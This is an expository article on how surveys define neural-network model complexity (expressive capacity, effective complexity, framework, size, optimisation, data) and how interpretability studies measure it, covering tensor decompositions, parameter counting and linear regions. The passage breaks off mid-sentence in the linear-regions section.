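# Model complexity in neural networks: how surveys define it and how interpretability studies use it

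## What "model complexity" means for a neural network

In machine learning, model complexity means either how complicated a relationship between inputs and outputs a model can represent, or how complicated a relationship a particular model does represent after training. In the 1990s, researchers were already measuring the complexity of decision trees and logistic regression, partly to weigh a model's accuracy against its simplicity. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks have learned and why they behave as they do, now often ask whether more complex networks are harder to explain. Their answers depend on what they count as complex.

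*Model Complexity of Deep Learning* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2021) sorts existing work on the complexity of neural networks under two definitions and four factors. Interpretability researchers have since used the four factors to decide what to vary and what to hold fixed in their experiments.

### Parameters, layers and training

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many small functions called neurons or units. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, a doctoral thesis on explaining image models, writes a neuron as σ(w·x + b). The neuron multiplies each of its inputs x by a weight w, adds up the products, adds a number b (the bias) and passes the total through an activation function σ. One common activation function, ReLU, leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. An older one, the sigmoid, turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. The activation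 function's graph must not be a straight line. If it were, stacking neurons would gain nothing, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

A network's neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. The network's depth is the number of hidden layers, and a layer's width is the number of neurons in it. The network's parameters are all of its weights and biases.

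Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, use networks small enough that their parameters can be counted by hand. A network with p inputs, one hidden layer of H units and a single output has (p + 2)H + 1 parameters, because each hidden unit has p weights and a bias, and the output has H weights and a bias. With three inputs and five hidden units, a size they use in their simulations, the total is 26. Fel gives much larger counts for image models: 25 million parameters for ResNet50, which slides small filters across a picture, and 632 million for ViT-H, which cuts the picture into patches and relates every patch to every other.

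Training sets the network's parameters automatically, using examples with known answers, such as photographs labeled "dog" or "cat". A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. The learning algorithm shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss on a small batch of examples, then repeats this with another batch. People choose the hyperparameters, such as the size of each shift, before training.

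Training accuracy is the share of training examples that the trained network gets right, and test accuracy is the share it gets right among examples not used in training. High training accuracy with low test accuracy indicates overfitting, which means the network has fitted quirks specific to the training examples instead of a pattern that also holds for new ones. A common way to reduce overfitting is regularisation, which adds a term to the loss that penalises complicated solutions.

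Test accuracy is not very informative unless the test examples are new to the network. Fel trained several networks on video frames of French railway signals. Neighbouring frames look almost alike, so Fel did not divide any video sequence between the training and test data. A ResNet50 reached 92% test accuracy with this split.

### Expressive capacity and effective complexity

Hu and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "model complexity" in deep learning. Expressive capacity, also called "representation capacity" or "expressive power", is the upper limit on how complicated a function an architecture can represent, over all settings of its parameters. Effective complexity, also called "practical complexity" or "usable capacity", is how complicated a function one trained network computes with its parameters fixed.

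Their example is the function f(x) = ax² + bx + c, with parameters a, b and c. No choice of parameters can produce a cubic curve, so the expressive capacity of this form is quadratic. When a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1, the function becomes f(x) = x + 1, a straight line. Its effective complexity is therefore only linear, even though the form still has three parameters and can represent a parabola.

To state the relation in general, let H be the hypothesis space, meaning the set of all functions that a fixed architecture can compute, and let h be one function in it. Hu and colleagues write EMC(h) for the effective complexity of h and MEC(H) for the expressive capacity of the whole set:

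MEC(H) = sup{EMC(h) : h ∈ H}

"Sup" is short for supremum, the smallest value that no member of the set exceeds. Capacity is therefore the complexity of the most complicated function the architecture could compute or, if no function is the most complicated, the limit that their complexity approaches. In the algebra example, where the score is the polynomial's degree, the supremum is 2, and any nonzero value of a attains it.

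The equation assumes a score that applies to single functions. Polynomial degree is such a score, and so is the number of linear regions, the pieces of the input space within which a ReLU network behaves as a linear function. Some classic measures of capacity are instead designed for whole families of functions. The VC dimension of a family is the size of the largest set of points that the family can sort into two classes in every possible way. A single function sorts any set of points in exactly one way, so scoring functions one at a time and taking the maximum would give nothing useful. The same problem arises with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family can fit random labels. The equation therefore describes well how the two ideas are related, but it does not give a way to compute one from the other under every measure.

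Hu and colleagues cite several studies in which a trained network's effective complexity may be far below its expressive capacity. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) examines the same gap in piecewise linear networks, comparing the number of linear pieces the architecture permits with the number present after training. Zhou and Landsittel, approaching the subject from statistics, add that more hidden layers or units do not bring a proportional increase in effective complexity. A network's size and the complexity of the function it computes are therefore different properties, and evidence about one is not enough to establish the other.

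Terminology varies between papers. *Calorimeter Shower Superresolution with Conditional Normalizing Flows* (2026), a work on simulating particle detectors, distinguishes "representational capacity" from "effective capacity". Representational capacity is close to what Hu and colleagues call expressive capacity. Effective capacity is a model's practical ability to capture the important features of its training data, given the amount of data, the noise and the optimisation method. It describes a model in a training situation, whereas effective complexity in the survey's sense describes one finished function.

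### The four factors

Hu and colleagues identify four factors that affect a network's complexity. These refine an earlier distinction, which they credit to Bonaccorso, between a network's static structure, which people fix before training, and its parameters, which training sets. The first factor, model framework, is the kind of network and its activation function. Model size covers the number of parameters and hidden layers, the width of those layers, and the number and size of filters. The optimisation process includes the objective, the learning algorithm and the hyperparameters. Data complexity covers the training data's number of dimensions, distribution and amount of information.

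Framework and size mainly affect the static structure. Choosing a framework determines the hypothesis space, and fixing the size restricts that space to a subset. Hu and colleagues show why depth matters here. If two networks have equal width, the deeper one can compute every function the shallower one can, because its first layers can copy the shallower network and its remaining layers can pass their input on unchanged. The deeper network's hypothesis space therefore contains the shallower network's, and its expressive capacity is at least as great. This argument requires layers that can pass an input on unchanged. Many modern networks have them by design, because a residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so a layer that contributes zero leaves the input as it was.

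A network's framework and size determine the range of effective complexity it could have after training. Where it ends up in that range depends on the optimisation process and the data, since these determine the parameter values. For example, the quadratic ax² + bx + c can represent only lines and parabolas. Fitting it will bring the coefficient a close to zero if the data points lie along a straight line, but not if they lie along a parabola. A penalty on large coefficients would push a towards zero in either case. Hu and colleagues give the corresponding cases for networks. L1 regularisation, which penalises the absolute size of the weights, constrains effective complexity. The same architecture, trained in the same way, also ends up with much lower effective complexity on data that a straight boundary can separate than on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

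The division is not entirely clean. Hu and colleagues add that the data distribution and the learning algorithm can also narrow the set of functions a model can learn, and so can affect its expressive capacity. Rademacher complexity, for example, depends on the data. Hu and colleagues report that researchers had hardly explored this effect for deep networks at the time.

Hu and colleagues present the four factors as aspects "affecting model complexity", and they treat measures of complexity separately: counts of linear regions, VC dimension, and various scores for trained networks. A learning algorithm, for example, is not a quantity, and changing it may raise, lower, or have no effect on the complexity of the function that a network learns. Model size looks most like a measure because it is a number and parameter counts do serve as a measure for simpler models. However, Hu and colleagues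 consider the parameter count of very limited use for deep networks, which tend to have far more parameters than they need. An experimenter who varies any of the four factors therefore still has to measure the trained network to find out whether and how its complexity changed.

### Why decision trees are easier to measure

Decision trees have had agreed measures of complexity for decades. A decision tree classifies a case through a series of questions. Each answer leads down one branch, until the branch ends in a leaf that gives the classification. Hu and colleagues describe two relatively well accepted measures, the number of leaves and the depth. Each leaf corresponds to one region of the input space, so the number of leaves measures how finely the tree divides that space. The depth is the largest number of questions that any case can require.

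These counts work partly because the fitting procedure adds each branch of a tree in response to the data, so the size of the finished tree reflects what it has learned. In a network, by contrast, the number of layers and units is set before training and does not change during it. Counting them shows the limit on how complex a function the network can represent, but little about the function it has learned. Hu and colleagues add that complexity measures generally depend on the model's structure, and that scores for different frameworks usually cannot be compared directly.

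*Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* (2022) nonetheless defines a common measure, "decision complexity", that puts several kinds of model on one axis. It is the number of nodes for a decision tree, the sum of nodes over all trees for a random forest, the number of features for a linear regression, and the number of connections for a neural network. For a neural network, though, this measures only size. The network with three inputs, five hidden units and one output has 20 connections before and after training, whatever it learns.

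An accepted measure of complexity also does not determine how easy a tree is to understand. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) compares two classification trees that both have a complexity of 3, although one is good and the other bad from a human reader's point of view.

### The complexity of a model and of its explanation

Much writing on explainable AI conflates complexity with a lack of interpretability. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) notes that authors often use complexity as the opposite of interpretability, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) lists studies that measure a model's interpretability by its size, such as its number of rules or the depth of its tree. When the terms are used this way, complex models are harder to interpret by definition, so testing whether they really are requires measuring complexity and interpretability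 separately.

An explanation of a model is often a smaller model that approximates it, and its complexity is separate from that of the original. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, calls this "explanation complexity" and gives an example. Suppose a researcher approximates an opaque model with a decision tree that turns out to be 40 levels deep. Nobody can understand a tree that large, so the researcher deletes everything below level 10. The explanation is now much simpler and probably less accurate, but the original model has not changed.

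There is a limit to how far such simplification can go without loss. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved that four things cannot all hold at once: a complex environment, a model that performs well in it, an explanation that people can interpret, and complete faithfulness of that explanation to the model's behaviour. By complete faithfulness they mean that the explanation and an input together suffice to compute the model's output probabilities to any desired precision. They do not try to define interpretability. They use only the fact that an interpretable explanation must be short. Their inequality, leaving out small terms, reads:

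expected log perplexity + length of the explanation ≥ expected value of C(Y | X)

Perplexity is a standard score for predictions, and lower values are better. C(Y | X) is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the correct output Y from the input X.

This should hold because the explanation can serve as part of such a program. A computer can recover the model's probabilities from a completely faithful explanation, and if the model predicts well, a short code is then enough to pick out the correct output. The explanation and code together form a program for Y, so their combined length is at least that of the shortest program for Y. If that shortest program is long, either the model predicts poorly or the explanation is long.

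The inequality does not include the number of parameters. A network with 600 million parameters whose final-layer weights are all zero gives the same answer to every input, so one sentence explains it completely. A faithful explanation is long because the function is complex (that is, it has high effective complexity), not because the architecture has high capacity. The theorem also concerns explanations of a model's entire behaviour, whereas most interpretability experiments study something narrower, such as a single prediction. Suzuki and Wang recommend this kind of partial explanation.

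### Flexibility and number of components

The word "complex" is also ambiguous when applied to scientific models in general. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, distinguish two ways a model can be simple. It can be inflexible, able to fit only a few of the patterns that data might show, or it can have few meaningful components, such as variables, causes or mechanisms.

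Adding adjustable components to a model makes it more flexible. For example, a regression with an extra input variable can fit more data sets. But a model with many fixed components can be inflexible. Quantum electrodynamics posits many theoretical entities, yet its predictions are so precise that very few possible observations would fit them. A model can also be flexible with few components. One non-linear model with a single parameter can trace anything from a straight line to the outline of an elephant.

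A neural network's expressive capacity is its flexibility, while its model size is a crude count of its parameters or units. Because the weights are adjustable, a bigger network of the same kind is usually more flexible, but training can weaken this link between size and flexibility. Dubova and colleagues illustrate this with polynomials fitted to data from a curve of degree three. Polynomials of degree three and degree one thousand both predict with low error, while one of degree twenty does worse. This is probably because common fitting procedures favour smooth solutions even when they are not explicitly required to.

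When Dubova and colleagues discuss interpretability, they treat complexity as the number of components, and they conclude that having few does not reliably make a model understandable. A large model that uses only a few parameters for any given input may be easier to follow than a small one that uses all of its parameters for every input. They also mention a model of working memory with thousands of simulated neurons, which is hard to understand neuron by neuron but informative at the level of brain areas. The number of components depends on the level at which one counts them, which for a neural network could be the parameter, the unit, the layer or some larger grouping.

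### What "interpretable" refers to

A model's interpretability is the degree to which people can understand what the model does and why. It has no single scale either, and studies measure it on quite different objects.

Many studies examine the results of an attribution method, which scores each part of an input by its importance to the model's output. In Fel's formal definition, the method takes a model and an input and returns one number for every input variable. For a photograph, the numbers form a heatmap. A saliency map, one common type, estimates how much a slight change in each pixel would affect the output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in their survey of interpretability methods, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that attribution shows which inputs matter but not how the model processes them. Different attribution methods can also give substantially different explanations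 of the same prediction.

Any explanation can be judged by its faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what the model relied on, and its plausibility, the degree to which it looks right to a person. If a network recognises dogs by the grass around them, a heatmap centred on the dog's face is plausible but unfaithful. Herman similarly distinguishes "descriptive" explanations, which stay as close to the model as their format allows, from "persuasive" ones, which give up some of that closeness to suit the user. Herman worries that evaluation by human judges will favour persuasive explanations.

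Unit interpretability is how well people can tell what activates a single unit of a network. In the easy case Barez and colleagues describe, a neuron in a language model is strongly active at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and manipulating it shifts the output towards or away from blue things. Many other neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts.

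A self-explanation is a language model's own account of why it gave an answer. It is easy to collect because it requires no access to the network's internals. But the model generates it the same way as any other text, and a fluent account can be highly plausible without being faithful to how the model reached the answer.

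## Model framework: comparing different kinds of network

The kinds of network that fall under model framework, the first of the four factors, differ mainly in how their units connect. In a fully connected network, every unit receives all the previous layer's outputs. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position of an image. A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries forward a hidden state, a list of numbers that depends on the items processed so far. A transformer uses self-attention to relate every item of its input to every other item. Hu and colleagues give feedforward and convolutional networks as examples of this factor, along with the sigmoid and ReLU activation functions.

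The same complexity measure usually works for networks of different sizes within one framework, but rarely for networks from different frameworks. Hu and colleagues therefore distinguish model-specific approaches, which rely on the structure of one type of network, from cross-model approaches, which can compare several types.

### A measure that depends on the activation function

Counting linear regions only works for some activation functions. A ReLU network has linear regions because its output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant as long as no unit switches between zero and a positive output. A sigmoid curves everywhere, so a sigmoid network generally has no linear regions, even if the function it computes is simple.

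Hu and colleagues describe a workaround that replaces each unit's curve with straight segments, using as few linear regions as possible while keeping the average change in the network's output below a chosen tolerance. The original network's complexity score is the approximate number of linear regions in the replacement. A stricter tolerance requires more segments, so the same sigmoid network can score higher or lower depending on the tolerance chosen. The score is not directly comparable to an exact count for a ReLU network, which involves no tolerance.

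Other measures have their own conditions. The Fisher-Rao norm, which is computed from a trained network's parameters and the gradients of its loss, assumes that σ(z) = σ′(z)z, where z is the input to the activation function σ and σ′ is the function's slope. ReLU meets this condition because its slope is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. The sigmoid does not, because at z = 0 it equals 0.5 while σ′(z)z equals 0.

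Comparing a convolutional network with a vision transformer requires a measure that suits both. In 2021 Hu and colleagues found that work on such comparisons was "still very limited". The example they discuss uses tensor decompositions.

### Tensor decompositions

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of axes, such as a list, which has one, or a table, which has two. In *Expressive power of recurrent neural networks*, Khrulkov, Novikov and Oseledets (2017) used tensors to work out how wide one kind of network must be to compute exactly the same function as another.

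They start with an input divided into d parts, such as the 16 patches that a 7-by-7 window cuts from a 28-by-28 image. A small layer turns each patch into m numbers, called features. The network's score for a class such as "bird" is then a weighted sum of products, each of which takes one feature from every patch:

l(X) = Σ W[i₁, …, i_d] · f_{i₁}(x₁) · … · f_{i_d}(x_d)

The tensor W has one weight for each way of picking one feature from every patch. With d patches and m features per patch, it holds m^d weights, which is about 4.3 billion for 16 patches with four features each.

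A tensor decomposition builds a large tensor like this out of small ones. Khrulkov and colleagues match three decompositions with three kinds of network:

- The canonical decomposition is a sum of simple products. It corresponds to a shallow network, with one hidden layer whose units each multiply together one number from every patch.
- The Tensor Train decomposition is a chain of small tensors, one per patch. It corresponds to a recurrent network, which works through the patches in order and passes a hidden state along.
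- The Hierarchical Tucker decomposition merges patches in pairs, then merges the results in pairs, and so on up a tree. It resembles a convolutional network.

The rank of a decomposition, roughly the number of pieces it needs, corresponds to the width of the network, so different kinds of network can be compared by width. The table gives the width each kind needs to reproduce a network of width r, provided there are more than r features per patch.

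| Network to reproduce | Recurrent | Convolutional | Shallow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, width r | r | at most r² | at least r^(d/2) |
| Convolutional, width r | at most r^(log₂(d)/2) | r | at least r^(d/2) |
| Shallow, width r | at most r | at most r | r |

The lower bounds for shallow networks hold for almost every setting of the other network's parameters, with negligible exceptions. For 16 patches and a width of 10, the recurrent and convolutional networks can each reproduce the other with a width of at most 100. A shallow network needs a width of at least 100 million. (The text of the survey by Hu and colleagues has convolutional networks needing exponentially greater width to match recurrent ones, but the table they reproduce there gives r².)

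A recurrent network can need fewer units than a shallow one to compute the same function. Suppose a network must compute (u₁·v₁)(u₂·v₂)(u₃·v₃) from six vectors of two numbers each, where u·v multiplies matching entries and adds the results. A recurrent network can read u₁, hold its two numbers, combine them with v₁ into a single number and move on to the next pair, so a width of 2 is enough. A shallow network has to expand the brackets into 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 products and needs a unit for each.

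In practice, when Khrulkov and colleagues trained recurrent and shallow networks of this type on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, the recurrent ones were only polynomially better. They suggest that functions suited to natural images may be among the exceptions to the theorem, that training may miss an existing compact solution, and that the theory leaves out the layer that computes the features. Neither kind of network did well on new images. Without regularisation, the best test accuracy was 45% for the recurrent networks and 20% for the shallow ones.

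These networks also multiply numbers where most practical ones apply an activation function. Khrulkov, Hrinchuk and Oseledets (2019), in *Generalized Tensor Models for Recurrent Neural Networks*, replaced the multiplication with a ReLU-like operation, max(x, y, 0), and compared the networks on inputs assembled from a fixed set of templates. With multiplication, almost every recurrent network required an exponentially wide shallow network to match it. With the ReLU-like operation, some still did, but for others a shallow network of width 1 was enough. These others filled a region of nonzero volume in the space of parameters, so they were no longer negligible exceptions.

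Khrulkov and colleagues expect the exceptions to be negligible at practical widths of 100 to 1,000. When they generated random recurrent networks with widths from 1 to 8, the share that needed a very wide shallow counterpart grew with width. They left attention, the central operation of transformers, to future work.

Rank is useful as a common scale because it compares networks by the functions they compute. But the theorems concern parameter settings in general and do not cover which settings training reaches, so they are better evidence about expressive capacity than about the effective complexity of trained networks.

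### Counting operations and tensors

Cooper, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Architectural Complexity of Neural Networks*, instead score the structure of a network's calculations, which lets them include transformers and newer designs. They treat a network as a system of operations on tensors and define five measures:

- Operation complexity is the number of operations.
- Tensor complexity is the number of tensors.
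- Arity complexity is the largest number of tensors that any single operation combines.
- Order complexity is the largest number of distinct axes in any single operation, counting an axis once if several tensors share it.
- Coupling-arity complexity is the largest number of tensors that share one axis in any operation.

A fully connected layer, for example, multiplies an input X by weights W:

Y[i, k] = Σ_j X[i, j] · W[j, k]

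This is one operation on two tensors, so its arity is 2. It has three distinct axes, i, j and k, so its order is 3. X and W share the axis j, so its coupling-arity is 2.

Cooper and colleagues score only the core block of each design. Their results for four well-known designs are below. A residual block is the repeating unit of a ResNet, made of two convolutions and a residual connection.

| Measure | Fully connected layer | Convolutional layer | Residual block | Self-attention |
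|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Tensor | 2 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Arity | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Order | 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Coupling-arity | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The tensor counts for the residual block and self-attention include the output, while the counts for the two single layers appear to leave it out.

Whether a transformer block is more complex than a convolutional one depends on which score in the table is used. Self-attention has a higher arity, but convolution has a higher order because it needs separate axes for the position of a patch, the position within the patch, and the input and output channels.

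The scores also depend on how the calculation is written. Self-attention is usually described as five operations that each combine two tensors. By regrouping the arithmetic, these can be merged into three operations, two of which combine three tensors. The function is the same, but the operation count falls from 5 to 3 and the arity rises from 2 to 3. Cooper and colleagues prefer the version with fewer operations in such cases.

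Cooper and colleagues generated 3,028 new networks to explore how more complex designs perform. Each starts with the first stage of an existing image model, either ResNet34 (convolutional) or Swin-T (a transformer), and adds one random block of two to five operations. They trained every network to classify small images, and accuracy varied widely. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the first stage of Swin-T scored 47.1% alone. One added block raised this to 55.0%, and another lowered it to 41.8%.

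The network that Cooper and colleagues highlight scored 65.5% on CIFAR-100 with 198,342 parameters, while MobileNetV2, a popular compact model with about 2.5 million parameters, scored 64.3%. So a block with high architectural complexity can be very efficient. This does not show that higher complexity tends to improve accuracy, because the highlighted network is a top performer among about 500 random ones. They plot accuracy against each measure but do not report a correlation. Their sample also has 2,330 networks of arity 4 but only 41 of arity 2, so it offers little basis for comparing low arity with high.

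By design, the measures count axes but not their lengths, so a layer of ten units and a layer of ten thousand get the same scores. The scores in the table also leave out activation functions, so swapping ReLU for a sigmoid would not change them. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that their approach gives no insight into what functions the networks compute or how they train. It describes architecture and cannot be used as a measure of expressive capacity or effective complexity.

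### The cost of answering questions about a model

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compare kinds of model by how much computation it takes to explain their decisions. Their models take a list of yes/no features, written as 1s and 0s, and either accept or reject it. They study three main queries:

- Minimum change required: would changing at most k features reverse the decision?
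- Minimum sufficient reason: are there k or fewer features whose current values guarantee the decision, whatever the other features are?
- Count completions: if only some features are known, how many ways of filling in the rest would the model accept?

A model that accepts when 4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ − 4 ≥ 0 will accept an input in which all three features are 1, because the total is 3. Changing only x₁ to 0 lowers the total to −1 and reverses the decision. The value x₁ = 1 is also a sufficient reason by itself, because the total is then at least 0 for all four combinations of x₂ and x₃.

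This model is a perceptron, a single unit that accepts an input when its weighted total is at least zero. Barceló and colleagues compare perceptrons with two other classes. Free binary decision diagrams are like decision trees, except that branches can rejoin, and no path tests the same feature twice. Multilayer perceptrons are fully connected networks, here with ReLU units in their hidden layers.

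A query's complexity class describes how the work of answering it grows with the size of the model and input in the worst case. Problems in P can be solved in polynomial time. For NP-complete problems, checking a proposed solution is quick, but no known algorithm always finds one in polynomial time. Computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still, and that #P-complete problems, which involve counting solutions, are harder than those. In this framework, one kind of model is more interpretable than another on a given query if the query has a lower complexity class for that kind of model.

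| Query | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | P | P | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The first query is easy for a perceptron because each feature contributes separately to the total. An algorithm can sort the features by how much changing each one would move the total towards the opposite decision, change the top k and check whether the decision changes. In a multilayer network, the effect of changing one feature can depend on the values of the others. For inputs of 0 or 1, the unit max(0, 1 − x) computes NOT, and max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes AND. A network can therefore encode any logical formula, and counting the inputs it accepts is as hard as counting the formula's solutions.

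If these complexity classes differ, as most computer scientists assume, decision diagrams rank as more interpretable than multilayer networks on all three queries, and perceptrons rank as more interpretable than multilayer networks on two. Perceptrons and multilayer networks tie on counting, although Barceló and colleagues show that a fast algorithm can approximate the count for perceptrons but, under standard assumptions, not for multilayer networks. Neither decision diagrams nor perceptrons rank as more interpretable than the other overall. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for ordinary decision trees, which people often treat as the standard example of an interpretable model.

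These classes do not separate shallow networks from deep ones. The minimum-change query is NP-complete even for networks with a few layers, and adding layers cannot move it to a higher class because one can still check a proposed change quickly by running the network. The other hardness results also need only a small, fixed number of layers.

Barceló and colleagues therefore turned to parameterized complexity, which treats k, the number of changes allowed, separately from the size of the network. This can show differences in difficulty between problems that are both NP-complete. For example, in a graph of points joined by lines, finding k points that together touch every line can be done in time proportional to 2^k times the size of the graph, which is manageable for small k even when the graph is huge. Researchers believe that no comparable algorithm exists for finding k points all joined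 to one another.

The theory sorts harder problems into a hierarchy of levels. For networks with 3t + 3 layers, the minimum-change query is at least as hard as level t and no harder than level 3t + 7. The query is therefore at level 10 or below for 6-layer networks (t = 1) and at level 11 or above for 36-layer networks (t = 11). If the levels are distinct, 6-layer networks are easier to explain in this sense than 36-layer networks. The bounds are too loose to separate 6 layers from 12, and the result covers only networks whose weights have a limited number of digits.

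The ranking is based on the worst case for each class of model, so it can be misleading about a particular trained network. A deep network that gives the same answer to every input belongs to the hardest class in the table, yet all three queries are trivial to answer for it. The ranking also leaves out convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformers. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that computational complexity is the definitive measure of interpretability, which is usually defined in terms of human understanding. For example, a computer can quickly find the smallest sufficient reason for a perceptron's decision, but if the perceptron has thousands of features, that reason may include hundreds of them.

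## Model size: parameters, depth and width

Model size is the easiest of the four factors to report because it can be determined from a network's design before training. But it has several measures, including parameter count, depth and width, and one network can be larger than another by one measure and smaller by another. Even the parameter count depends on which parameters are included.

### Counting parameters

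A fully connected layer with n inputs and m units has (n + 1)m parameters. For example, a network that sorts 28-by-28 greyscale images of digits into ten classes might have 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs. Its hidden layer has 785 × 100 = 78,500 parameters and its output layer has 101 × 10 = 1,010, for a total of 79,510. Nearly all of them are in the hidden layer because it receives the pixels. With 56-by-56 images and the same number of hidden units and outputs, the total would be 314,710.

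A convolutional layer shares its weights across positions, and the usual convention counts a shared weight once. In a layer with 100 filters of 3 by 3 pixels, each filter has nine weights and a bias, for a total of 1,000 parameters. The filters produce 78,400 outputs when applied at all 784 positions of the digit image. A fully connected layer with that many outputs would need 61.5 million parameters.

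Because of parameter sharing, two networks with similar parameter counts can require very different amounts of computation. PyTorch's reference table, *Models and pre-trained weights*, includes two vision transformers that divide images into patches of different sizes. ViT-B/16 uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels and has 86.6 million parameters, while ViT-B/32 uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels and has 88.2 million. ViT-B/16 has four times as many patches to process with nearly the same number of parameters, and it needs about four times as many arithmetic operations.

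A language model's parameter count depends on whether one includes the embedding, a table in which the model looks up a list of d numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, give the number of embedding parameters as (h + v)d, where v is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and h is the longest input the model accepts. The h applies only if the model also learns a list of numbers for each position. Their experiments use the GPT-2 vocabulary, which has 50,257 tokens, so at 768 numbers per token the table has 38.6 million entries. Some models reuse the table at the output to score candidates for the next token, and then the total also depends on whether one counts the table once or twice.

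The choice of whether to count the embedding has had expensive consequences. Two influential studies examined how developers should divide a larger computing budget between a larger model and more training text. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found that the best parameter count grows as the budget to the power 0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in the Chinchilla study, found a power of 0.50. With ten times the budget, the best model would be 5.4 times as large under the first rule and 3.2 times as large under the second.

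Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding, and they had studied fairly small models. Pearce and Song fitted a formula to the sizes of the Chinchilla models, where N is the number of parameters outside the embedding:

total = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

By this formula, when N rises tenfold from 1 million to 10 million, the total rises only from 5.7 million to 20.2 million. Size therefore appears to grow faster among small models if one excludes the embedding. Pearce and Song checked this by training five language models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. They found a power of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they excluded the embedding. They recommend reporting the total. The choice matters much less for large models, since the embedding makes up about half of the total when N is 10 million but under 5% when N is a billion.

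In image classifiers, the size of the last layer depends on the number of classes. PyTorch's ResNet-18 has 11,689,512 parameters with 1,000 classes, while a ten-class version in another library, Holocron, has 11.2 million.

Pruning also changes the count. It removes weights that contribute little, often by setting them to zero. If someone prunes 90% of the weights in the 784-100-10 network, 7,940 weights and 110 biases remain in use, a total of 8,050 parameters, but the file may still store all 79,510. Either total is a defensible figure for the network's size.

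The gap between ways of counting parameters is widest in mixture-of-experts models. Some layers of these models consist of many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. Developers therefore report both total parameters and active parameters, which are those used to process a single token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports 816 billion total parameters and 42 billion active ones. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025), which describes a since-replaced model, reports 675 billion and 41 billion. Meta's model is 21% larger than Mistral's in total parameters and 2% larger in active parameters.

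In a mixture-of-experts model, the total parameter count is more relevant to expressive capacity, since any expert may matter for some input. The active count, which covers only the parameters used for a given token, is closer to what a researcher must trace to explain one step of an answer. It can understate the work of explaining a whole answer, because the router may send each token to different experts.

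### When depth and parameter count disagree

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) compares explanations from image models of different sizes and measures complexity by parameter count. The paper lists DenseNet-121 at 6.9 million parameters and ResNet-18 at 11.2 million. The numbers in the names count the layers with weights, so the DenseNet has almost seven times as many of these layers as the ResNet but 38% fewer parameters.

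The table lists Cedro and Chlebus's parameter counts beside PyTorch's, in order of size. PyTorch's counts are higher mainly because they include an output layer for 1,000 classes, whereas Cedro and Chlebus trained their networks on yes/no tasks.

| Network | Layers | Parameters, Cedro and Chlebus (millions) | Parameters, PyTorch (millions) | Operations per image, PyTorch (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
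| DenseNet-121 | 121 | 6.9 | 8.0 | 2.83 |
| ResNet-18 | 18 | 11.2 | 11.7 | 1.81 |
| DenseNet-169 | 169 | 12.5 | 14.1 | 3.36 |
| DenseNet-201 | 201 | 18.1 | 20.0 | 4.29 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | 21.3 | 21.8 | 3.66 |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 23.5 | 25.6 | 4.09 |
| ResNet-101 | 101 | 42.5 | 44.5 | 7.80 |

DenseNets can be deep but have few parameters because each step adds only a few outputs. Every layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block directly, so no layer has to pass on information from the layers before it. Each step in a DenseNet-121 block adds the outputs of 32 filters, while the widest layers of ResNet-18 have 512 filters each.

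A network with few layers can also have many parameters. VGG-11, an older convolutional network, has 11 layers and 132.9 million parameters, more than twice as many as the 152-layer ResNet. More than 90% of VGG-11's parameters are in its last three layers, which are fully connected.

Within each family in the table, models with more layers also have more parameters. An experiment that compares only ResNets therefore cannot show whether depth or parameter count causes a difference in results. Adding DenseNets would separate the two, but it would also change how the layers connect, which is part of the model framework.

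### Linear regions

The parameter count also doesn't show what a network gains from having its units in several layers instead of one. Theorists have studied this by counting linear regions, the connected pieces of the input space on which a ReLU network's function is linear. A function with more regions can bend in more places, so *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) compares architectures by the maximum number of regions each can have.

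For a single hidden layer, this maximum comes from a classic problem in geometry, as *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) explains. A ReLU unit switches between zero and a positive output where w·x + b = 0. If the network has two inputs, that is a straight line across the plane, and the linear regions are the pieces into which all the units' lines cut the plane. The first line makes two pieces. After that, the nth line can cross each of the earlier lines once, which adds at most n pieces. In general, n units with n₀ inputs give at most

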